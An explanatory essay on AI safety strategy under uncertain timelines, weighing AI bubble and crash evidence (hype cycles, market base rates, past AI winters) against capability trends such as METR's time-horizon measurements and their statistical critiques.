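# AI safety strategy when hype cycles and technology forecasts are unreliable

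## What hype cycles, bubbles and capability trends measure

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Much of its work takes years to produce results, so planning it requires some estimate of how soon very capable AI will arrive. In the field, a person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. That level is often transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

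Suppose that in December 2026 a funder can pay for only one of two projects. One builds tests for deceptive behaviour in the models that companies will release next year, and should produce something useful within two years. The other trains doctoral students to develop a theory of how neural networks come to have goals, and needs about ten years. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the theory will come about seven years too late. If it arrives in 2045, the tests will be long obsolete and the field may lack a theory it badly needs. A researcher choosing a specialism faces the same problem.

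News coverage is not much help because it carries two messages that seem to conflict. One is that AI is a bubble. CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported in September 2026 that some Wall Street analysts thought the long run in AI stocks was ending. By late November, AI shares were falling hard. The economist Dean Baker welcomed the fall in *The AI Bubble* (2026), comparing the boom to central planners pouring money into antiquated factories and arguing that the sooner the bubble burst, the better.

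The other message is that AI is accelerating. A week after Baker, the investor David Cahn wrote that "the fundamentals behind AI have never been stronger". Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, pointed to recent jumps in what AI can do in hardware engineering and chip design. Cahn invests in early-stage companies and relied partly on a product demonstration, which is reason to discount these claims somewhat. But Cahn agreed with Baker that capital spending had reached unsustainable levels. Their views are mostly compatible, since Baker is writing about where money goes and Cahn about what AI can do.

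A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify. Because nobody knows those earnings while prices are rising, people usually recognise a bubble only after it has burst. The bubble narrative uses the claim that investors have overvalued AI as a reason to expect slower AI progress. That inference might be right, but it needs its own argument, and the word "hype" makes that argument easy to skip.

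### Four things people call hype

People who say that AI is overhyped may be talking about attention, about money, about use or about ability.

Attention is how much people talk about a technology and how much they expect of it. It is hard to measure directly, so researchers use proxies. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023), a review of academic research on hype, lists patent activity, media coverage and media searches among them.

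Asset prices affect investment, since a high share price makes it cheap for a company to raise money and build things. But the two can diverge for a while. For example, a firm that has signed contracts for data centres may have to keep building them after its shares have halved.

Adoption is how many people and organisations use the technology, and how deeply. Estimates depend heavily on how deep the use must be to count. Gartner, a firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy, found in a survey that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across multiple business units or taken an "AI-first approach". About 11% of respondents did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025, which suggests some caution about companies' answers about AI in general.

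Capability is what the best AI systems can do, whether or not anybody pays for it. A capability trend is a series of capability measurements over time. One widely used series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Timelines are forecasts of capability. The other quantities matter to a safety planner only to the extent that they affect capability, help to predict it, or change how much money and political interest safety work can attract.

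These quantities influence each other. Attention brings in investment, which pays for chips. Developers use the chips to build better models, which attract more users. But these effects take time and some are weak, so one quantity can fall while another rises.

For example, Gartner (2026) forecast in January 2026 that worldwide spending on AI would rise 44% that year, to $2.52 trillion, even though its analyst John-David Lovelock placed AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment" throughout 2026 in the same press release. *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the firm had raised its forecast to $2.7 trillion by September.

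Disappointment with AI can coexist with rising spending because the two come largely from different companies. The disappointed companies had bought AI for ambitious projects and now wanted proven results. Much of the spending comes from technology firms building infrastructure, which Gartner forecast in January would add $401 billion. The word "trough" therefore describes disappointment among buyers, and AI spending was still rising in 2026.

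### Where the hype cycle comes from

The trough is part of the hype cycle, Gartner's model of how expectations of a new technology rise, collapse and recover. Jackie Fenn, a new analyst at the firm, introduced the model in a January 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Word Spy's *hype cycle* entry credits Howard Fosdick with an earlier, closely related phrase, "hype curve".

Fenn was writing for companies that buy technology. *After Hype*, by the Edinburgh researchers Pollock and Williams, is a book on the business of technology advice. Its chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* describes how the chart started as an "adopter beware" message and later became a guide to timing, with the trough as a possible moment to move in ahead of competitors. Both uses help a company decide whether to buy a technology yet, which is not the question a safety researcher is asking.

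Gartner divides the hype cycle into five phases. The adoption figures below come from the firm's early guide, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003).

1. Innovation trigger. A breakthrough or public demonstration brings publicity. Usually there is no usable product, only laboratory prototypes.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. Success stories circulate, along with a good many failures. Start-ups crowd in, while most large companies watch. Almost nobody has adopted the technology yet.
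3. Trough of disillusionment. Trials fail, sometimes in public, and interest wanes. Weaker suppliers merge or go under.
4. Slope of enlightenment. Companies work out what the technology is actually good for, and second- and third-generation products appear. At the start of this phase often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off, typically from about 30% of the target audience.

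Linden and Fenn wrote that a "normal" technology takes five to eight years to go through the hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging take two to four years, and "long-fuse" ones such as e-mail and the internet take one or two decades. As special cases, they listed "ghost" technologies that work but find too few buyers, technologies that go extinct before the plateau, and "phoenix" technologies that keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

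Artificial intelligence was on their list of phoenixes. It was also one of several long-fuse technologies that seemed to be "perpetually emerging". This makes it hard to read a date off the chart. If AI is a normal technology and the clock starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the plateau, when mass adoption takes off, begins between late 2027 and late 2030. Even a planner who trusts the model completely therefore cannot count on a quiet decade. If AI is a phoenix, the model implies another slump and another revival but gives no date for either.

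### Two curves on one axis

The hype cycle's shape combines two simpler curves. In later work with a Gartner colleague, Mark Raskino, Fenn described a bell curve of enthusiasm and disappointment, followed by an S-curve of the technology's performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Adding the two curves on the same axis produces a hump, a dip and a long climb. Linden and Fenn's guide divides the chart similarly, attributing the first part mainly to media hype and the second mainly to performance gains and growing adoption.

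But what is the axis? In 2003 the label was "visibility". Later versions have "expectations". Enthusiasm and performance have no common unit, so adding them requires somebody to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Write the height of the chart at time *t* as

H(t) = a·B(t) + b·S(t)

where B is the bell curve of enthusiasm, S is the S-curve of maturity, and a and b are the weights that turn them into the same unit. Once enthusiasm has peaked, B falls while S rises. The total H can fall only while a·|B′(t)| is larger than b·S′(t), that is, while weighted enthusiasm drains away faster than weighted maturity builds up. Say that over two years enthusiasm drops by 60 points and maturity gains 30. With equal weights the chart drops by 30 points and there is a trough. Count maturity three times as heavily and exactly the same history ends 30 points higher than it began. Nothing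 in the model fixes the weights.

Linden and Fenn partly concede this. They write that fast-track technologies, whose performance takes off early, bypass the peak and the trough. In the notation above, S′ is large early on and H never turns down. Whether a technology has a trough therefore depends on how fast it improves, which is what a planner wants to learn from the chart.

Gartner's criteria for placing a technology also change along the curve. Its analysts decide each position by consensus, and according to the 2003 guide they go more by hype than by maturity early on, then give hype less weight later. Each technology has its own vertical scale. The same technology can also have two positions. The guide put speech recognition on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. "AI is in the trough" is therefore a panel of analysts' judgement about some use of AI by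 some group of buyers. Gartner's 22% figure also fits oddly with that judgement, because it is much closer to the 30% that marks the plateau than to the 5% or less at the foot of the slope. The comparison is loose, since the guide's percentages are shares of a target audience and the 22% is a different measure.

The hype cycle still has some value. Shi and Herniman note that the usual alternative, an S-curve of adoption, has little or no predictive power before a technology has its first users, and most of the hype curve covers that earlier period. Expectations also influence investment, so they are worth studying. But Shi and Herniman criticize the model for being unclear about whether it measures expectation or visibility, and they doubt that the measure carries over from one group of people to another. Technologies also may not follow the curve in practice. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir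 and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and found incongruences.

The part of the hype cycle that matters for timelines is the S-curve, which never goes down. In Linden and Fenn's description of the trough, trials continue and suppliers keep improving their products while the press loses interest. So the hype cycle itself gives no reason to expect capability to stall during a trough. A more obvious reason to expect a stall is funding, since progress may slow if investors stop paying for chips and researchers. That argument is about bubbles and doesn't depend on the hype cycle.

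### Three ways to plan

A planner who has kept these quantities apart still has to do something on Monday morning. There are three broad positions.

One strategy is to plan for a slump. The argument starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Railways and the early internet both had booms that ended in crashes, and AI went through "winters" in the 1970s and around 1990, when funding and interest fell sharply. If another slump is coming, ten-year projects become more attractive, and safety organisations should save money for when funding is scarce. The argument depends on whether those cases are comparable to the present one, and on whether a fall in investment would slow capability progress by much.

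A second position is to plan around capability trends. Its supporters note that measured capabilities have kept rising through changes in enthusiasm for AI, and they extrapolate from that. They may agree that AI shares are overpriced but don't think it matters much. This position favours the two-year project and other work that would be ready in time. The risk is that the trends change, or that the tests behind them leave out whatever makes real work hard. Supporters also cannot ignore the market entirely, because the chips needed to sustain the trends cost money.

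The remaining option is to choose work that doesn't depend on which side of the argument is right. Planners call this a robust strategy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many possible futures but isn't necessarily the best in any of them. Tests that researchers can keep adapting to new models might qualify, as might training people who can switch problems when the evidence changes. This may be a sensible compromise, but there may be few projects that hold up in both 2029 and 2045. A funder who splits the money between the tests and the theory may also end up with two projects that are each too small to finish.

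## The case for planning around a slump

The argument for expecting a slump has four steps. AI companies are spending far more than they earn. Booms like this one usually end in a crash. A crash would cut the money available for AI research. Finally, many people came to believe in short timelines through the same optimism that drove up share prices, so their timelines are probably too short.

Few people defend all four steps. Investors and economists mostly argue for the first two. Central banks worry about the first and about what a crash would do to the financial system. The last step comes mainly from critics of AI, some of whom think the idea of imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is part of the sales pitch.

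### Spending ahead of revenue

In a March interview for The Ringer, *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky called AI probably one of the five largest capital-spending bubbles, alongside canals, railways and fibre optics. He credited it with 50 to 80% of GDP growth, depending on the quarter. In February, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put the spending announced by the four biggest platform companies at $650 billion.

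*When it all comes crashing down*, a late-2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that meeting the demand for computing power would require $500 billion of new data centres a year. Paying for them would take $2 trillion in annual revenue, and Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. According to the article, by June 2025 Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were putting 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending and had begun to borrow heavily.

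Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin that he was concerned to see more and more complicated financing, which he considers typical of bubbles. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. When a seller funds its own customer, the sale is weak evidence of demand, and trouble at one company quickly spreads to the other.

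Official bodies share some of this concern. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, which the Bulletin quotes, warned that disappointing AI earnings could trigger "an abrupt repricing of tech stocks" and end the investment boom. The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bank added AI to its existing worries about share valuations, public debt and risky corporate lending. By October the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. Its November report estimated that AI-related bonds from the largest data-centre owners alone would exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) says these bonds make up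 around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

These warnings are weak support for long timelines, because a central bank's concern is whether lenders will get their money back. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) lists what worried the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, in November: markets might overvalue the returns, profits might arrive late, or the public might lose trust in AI. Late profits can ruin a lender even if the technology works as promised. In the same remarks, Bailey credited AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected.

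The best objection to the first step is that revenue is also growing extremely fast. By the time the journalist Derek Thompson conducted the Ringer interview, he had become less confident that AI was a bubble. In the usual story, associated with the economist Carlota Perez, builders of a general-purpose technology get far ahead of its revenue. Thompson thought AI in 2026 looked like a rare exception, and cited the payments firm Stripe, which had never seen a generation of companies grow revenue as quickly. This growth is a problem for anyone still relying on the 2025 numbers, but it isn't decisive, because a company can triple its sales and still earn much less than its suppliers have spent on data centres for it.

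### How often booms end in crashes

Many investors regard the second step as common sense. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said in a March 2026 interview that easy gains attract other people who want to get rich, and "that's why we end up with bubbles". Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a reset in which dozens of companies would be unable to sustain their spending. But people tend to remember the booms that crashed, so estimating a base rate requires also counting the ones that didn't.

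In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You responded to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. They searched US stock returns from 1926 to 2014 for every industry that had returned at least 100% within two years, both in absolute terms and after subtracting the market's return. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a peak at some point in the next two years.

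They found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 crashed. They then repeated the exercise on stocks in 31 other countries and found 107 run-ups, of which 53 crashed.

| Rise over the previous two years | US industries that crashed within two years | Sectors in other countries that crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Any (the base rate) | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% | 50% |
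| 150% or more | 80% | 67% |

In the US data, a doubling raises the chance of a crash from about one in seven to about one in two. This is good evidence that steep rises are dangerous, and it's the best figure in support of the slump argument. But one in two is too low to justify "usually", unless AI belongs in the bottom row, which contains only 15 American cases.

Even the 40 cases come from a smaller number of separate booms. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment are counted separately for the late 1990s, although they were all part of the dot-com boom, and four industries from 1929 are also counted separately. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistics for this clustering, but planners should still treat the sample as a modest number of episodes.

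Timing is harder to predict than the crash itself. In the cases that did crash, prices peaked about half a year after the industry first met the threshold, having risen another 30% on average. In Germany, the dot-com peak came 23 months after the threshold was met. Crashes also count only if they happen within two years. If an AI-related industry first qualified in early 2024 and hadn't fallen by 40% by early 2026, it would count as a boom that did not crash, even if it crashed in 2027. Some industries keep rising for years. American health stocks doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

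The study also bears on Thompson's objection. Greenwood and colleagues found that sales growth did not distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that survived, although it had some predictive value abroad. Better warning signs were rising volatility, heavy issuing of new shares, sudden acceleration in prices, and young firms outperforming old ones. AI's booming revenue is therefore less reassuring about share prices than it sounds. But the borrowing that alarms the Bank of England isn't quite the study's warning sign either, because that sign was the issuing of shares rather than bonds.

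These rates cover industries of every kind, including coal and airlines. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* looked specifically at new technologies. It examined the share prices of companies that commercialised 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. It defines a bubble as a rapid rise followed by a decline, so the 73% isn't comparable with the 53% above. The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public, and more likely to become valuable as other people built on them. AI would presumably score highly on all three.

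Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, were less interested in the overall rate than in why some innovations have bubbles and others don't. They studied 58 innovations from between 1850 and 1970 and tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. Four conditions made a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about who will make money from the technology, and how
- "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on that technology and whose shares the public can buy
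- a story about the technology that gets investors to believe the same thing
- an influx of novice investors.

Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children without causing financial speculation, while radio went through a large boom and bust. Goldfarb has since applied the test to AI and scored it 8 out of 8.

Their best example is electric street lighting, because it compares two cities that used the same technology. The inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879. Wealthy local investors, many of whom knew Brush, funded the business, and its shares were hardly traded. In London, companies using the same system sold shares to the public, and small investors could trade them on two weeks' credit. London had a bubble in 1882 but Cleveland did not, because of the difference in how people could invest.

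The four conditions are partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble when novices or foolish arguments drove it, so we should expect to find novices and stories in bubbles. They also say that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. An 8 out of 8 means that AI closely resembles past bubbles, but it doesn't mean that a crash is certain.

### The AI winters

The third step, that a crash would cut research, rests partly on the two AI winters. People in the field had promised too much before each one.

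The first AI winter is easiest to see in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a supposed bridge between them, mostly robots and general problem-solving programs. He saw some value in the first two and very little in the bridge. His main technical complaint was combinatorial explosion. A program may be able to search through the possible moves or plans in a toy problem, but their number multiplies with each extra step, so a realistic problem soon has too many to search.

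The council then cut support for AI at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress pressed the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to fund work with clear military uses. DARPA moved money away from open-ended AI research and let a large programme on understanding speech end in 1976.

AI research continued on a smaller scale. Researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed the programming language Prolog during the 1970s. A Stanford group built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules taken from medical specialists. Such programs, called expert systems, became the basis of the next boom.

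That boom had paying customers. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure its orders and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies rushed to copy it. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main language of AI research. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed, because ordinary workstations could by then run the same software for much less. Companies lost faith in expert systems more slowly. People had to write and update thousands of rules by hand, and the systems could make absurd mistakes in cases the rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its AI spending again in the late 1980s, and Japan's ten-year "fifth generation" computer project ended in 1992 without reaching its more ambitious goals.

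Yet the years around this second winter, when investors in Lisp machines lost their money, produced much of the basis for modern AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs were using it to read handwritten digits.

In one respect, this precedent understates the danger of a slump. The research that survived was cheap enough for a professor with a workstation to continue through a decade of little funding. Training a leading model now takes enormous numbers of chips, so a loss of funding could hurt progress much more. On the other hand, AI in the 1970s depended on a few government offices, so one sceptical report could do great damage. Today's money comes from many companies in several countries. Even if the four platform companies halved the $650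 billion they had announced, $325 billion would remain.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the analogy. In both winters, the technology disappointed people before funding fell. Lighthill complained, correctly, that the programs did not scale up. The slump argument depends on the reverse order, in which investors leave for financial reasons and progress slows as a result. That could happen, but the winters aren't examples of it. They are a better precedent for the view that AI capability is already stalling, which has to be checked by measuring capability.

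### From prices to capability

The slump argument is weakest on technical progress. Greenwood and colleagues counted falls in share prices, and Goldfarb and Kirsch studied speculation, but neither study measured whether the technology stopped improving afterwards.

The innovation studies even provide some evidence the other way. Historians picked the "major" innovations in hindsight, so the 73% figure is mostly a rate of bubbles among technologies that succeeded. If AI is in a bubble, it has that in common with most of those technologies. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* also found that the companies behind the innovations beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end.

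A crash may even be a side effect of a technology's success. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006) presents a model in which prices rise and collapse even though all investors are rational. At first investors don't know how productive a new technology will be, but they can spread the risk because only a few small firms depend on it. If the technology does well, the whole economy adopts it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by diversifying. They then demand a higher return for bearing it, which pushes prices down. Investors in this model can't predict the "bubble", although it is visible in hindsight. Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that crashes are more predictable than that, although they accept that their crash evidence alone doesn't prove investors irrational.

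Radio shows how far share prices can diverge from a technology's progress. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America peaked at $568 in 1929 and cost $15 in 1932, a fall of 97%. They did not regain the 1929 level until the 1960s, as Goldfarb and Kirsch recount, and by then the company was making most of its money from television. Anyone who used the share price to plan for the future of broadcasting would have been badly misled.

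Still, crashes sometimes do slow a technology down. After the London lighting bubble burst, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that held back electric lighting. London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York were lit. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that British engineers lost years of practice. But the crash delayed adoption in one country while others kept developing the technology. An AI crash might also slow some countries more than others. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China was less exposed, because its policy favours using AI in factories and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. That preference is also a reason to doubt that China would simply take the lead in frontier models.

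The people who have thought most about how a crash would affect AI labs post on the AI safety community's own forums. *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, predicted that the bubble would burst by 2027. Its main concern is political. It argues that a crash would leave the labs short of money and distracted, and urges people worried about AI to prepare now to restrict them when that happens. It also criticises the safety community for advising institutions on the assumption that models will rapidly become generally useful.

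The replies describe the third step in more detail. One commenter pointed out that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, whereas data centres need years of use to pay for themselves, so research would be among the first things cut. Another described a loop in which progress on models slows, investors withdraw, labs cut costs, and progress slows further. A third put the chance that spending on AI research would halve at some point before AI reached human level at 50%, but the chance of a cascading market crash at only 25%. Several replies disagreed, arguing that chips left over from the boom would become cheap and that rich backers such as Microsoft and Amazon could rescue a failing lab. The original poster accepted the point about cheap chips and found it worrying, because the remaining researchers could use them to try new designs.

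The fourth step tries to avoid this dispute by treating a crash as evidence about AI, whether or not it causes any delay. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) describes the boom as a trillion-dollar, one-way bet that superintelligence is imminent. If investors are making that bet, a crash would mean that many of them had stopped believing superintelligence was imminent. *AI Bubble 2027*, from the critic Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, mocks a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress as a scary story told in an authoritative tone, and instead sets out what would burst the bubble.

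Anyone who has cited the billions flowing into AI as a sign that transformative AI is near should accept billions flowing out as a sign that it is further away. But this argument has little force against people whose timelines come from measurements of what models can do. It also assumes that the market is pricing in superintelligence. Many investors may be paying for something more ordinary, such as software that makes office workers faster. If competition drove down the price of that software, they could lose a lot of money without the models becoming any less capable.

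A long delay could be much less likely than a crash, as a rough calculation illustrates. If the 53% estimate for a crash is right, and there's a 60% chance that a crash would halve spending on frontier research and a 50% chance that halving it would delay transformative AI by more than three years, then the chance of such a delay by this route is about 16%. The 60% and 50% are invented, and somebody who thinks progress depends almost entirely on money would choose higher figures. Even so, a person could be nearly certain that AI is a bubble and still have little reason to expect a long delay.

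## The case for planning around capability trends

Researchers can test AI systems by giving them tasks and recording which tasks they finish. These records are more direct evidence of what AI can do than share prices, which are indirect evidence at best. People who plan around capability trends base their timelines on these records, regardless of how investors and the press feel about AI.

Extrapolating from past capability is simple because it avoids having to guess how prices affect budgets and how budgets affect research. Steady trends have also been a good basis for forecasting some other technologies. Measured trends can show that optimists, as well as sceptics, are wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant agents with eight-hour time horizons by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025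 so far)* (2025), he reported that nothing like that had happened. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024.

By November 2026, new evidence was leading some people to shorten their timelines. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a "strong update towards shorter timelines", because AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised.

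### How METR measures time horizons

METR is best known for its chart of time horizons, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress, as calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's length by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer program can mark. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts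 as two hours long.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

A more able agent has a higher α. The slope β sets how sharply the agent's chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% time horizon p is one half, so the left side is zero and log₂ t = α/β. If α is 5, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is about 320 minutes. At 80% success the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is about 65 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without reviewing the results.

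The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means that the horizon itself grows exponentially:

h(d) = h₀·2^(d/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of days since then and D is the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor is an agent equally likely to succeed at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

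### The figures so far

The original study covered models from 2019 to early 2025. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of this apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks rather than from AI progress.

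Over the following months, models reached the limit of what the chart could reliably measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page listed no later update when Metavert checked in October.

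On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of tests that replaces the earlier one and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

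Take 40 hours as the horizon in November 2026. The choice of doubling time then makes a large difference:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Date when the horizon reaches a work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 145 hours | 530 hours | late 2029 |
| 131 days | 275 hours | 1,900 hours | late 2028 |

After two years, an agent could do about three months of work if time horizons double every 196 days, or nearly a year's if they double every 131 days. At 3.6 months per doubling, it could do about 4,000 hours. The faster rates fit the recent past better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A 131-day doubling time would bring that to 37 hours a year later, close to a work week, compared with 19 hours at the 196-day rate.

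After two years, the horizons on the two trends differ by nearly a factor of four, but the trends reach a horizon of one work year only 12 months apart. That is a small difference for somebody choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one. Neither date is a forecast of transformative AI, because nobody has established how long a horizon would be enough.

### Choosing experiments and solving hard mathematics

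Time horizons mostly measure software work, so it helps to look at other series too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments. It has eight open-ended AI research problems. On each, a model decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Every model works with the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip.

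Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and kept the best human attempt at each problem. A model that reaches the same score with half the computing gets a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 2.3, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

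But the models' final scores show no such acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be right, because if extra experiments raise the score only slowly, a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's score with far fewer of them. The multiplier is probably more relevant to timelines, because AI companies want their experiments to use less computing power. Still, the evidence for acceleration comes from eight problems and less than a year of data.

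Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that capability has no scale on which each extra unit is always the same amount of improvement, as there is for temperature with degrees Celsius. Without such a scale, Lewis thinks, nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". That seems right, but planners often only need to estimate when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work, and that date doesn't depend on the scale used for capability.

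Progress in mathematics has been even more abrupt. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems had become too easy to show differences between the leading models.

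FrontierMath scores went from almost complete failure to almost complete success in 14 months, so it is risky to plan on AI staying bad at something because it is bad at it now. The scores are useless for extrapolation, however, because they are now near their ceiling.

### Errors that blur the trend

Some objections to these measurements should worry a planner more than others. If METR has overstated every horizon by the same factor k, its estimate of the doubling time D is still correct, and the trend reaches each level D·log₂ k days later than estimated. With a doubling time of 131 days, if true horizons are half the measured ones, the delay is only 131 days. An error that grows from one model to the next is more serious because it makes the estimate of D wrong.

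METR measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the formula above, that shifts the trend about five months later or earlier.

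ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the slope. If they did, growth has presumably been faster than METR thinks, because a typical professional would need longer than the recorded times for the hardest tasks.

Another problem is that longer tasks are not always harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the progress after 2023 was less impressive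 than it looked.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and growth continued after models had left the easy stretch. In METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released about nine months later. At that rate, the horizon doubled roughly every 113 days. This compares only two models, but growth should have slowed by then if the easy stretch had produced the whole trend.

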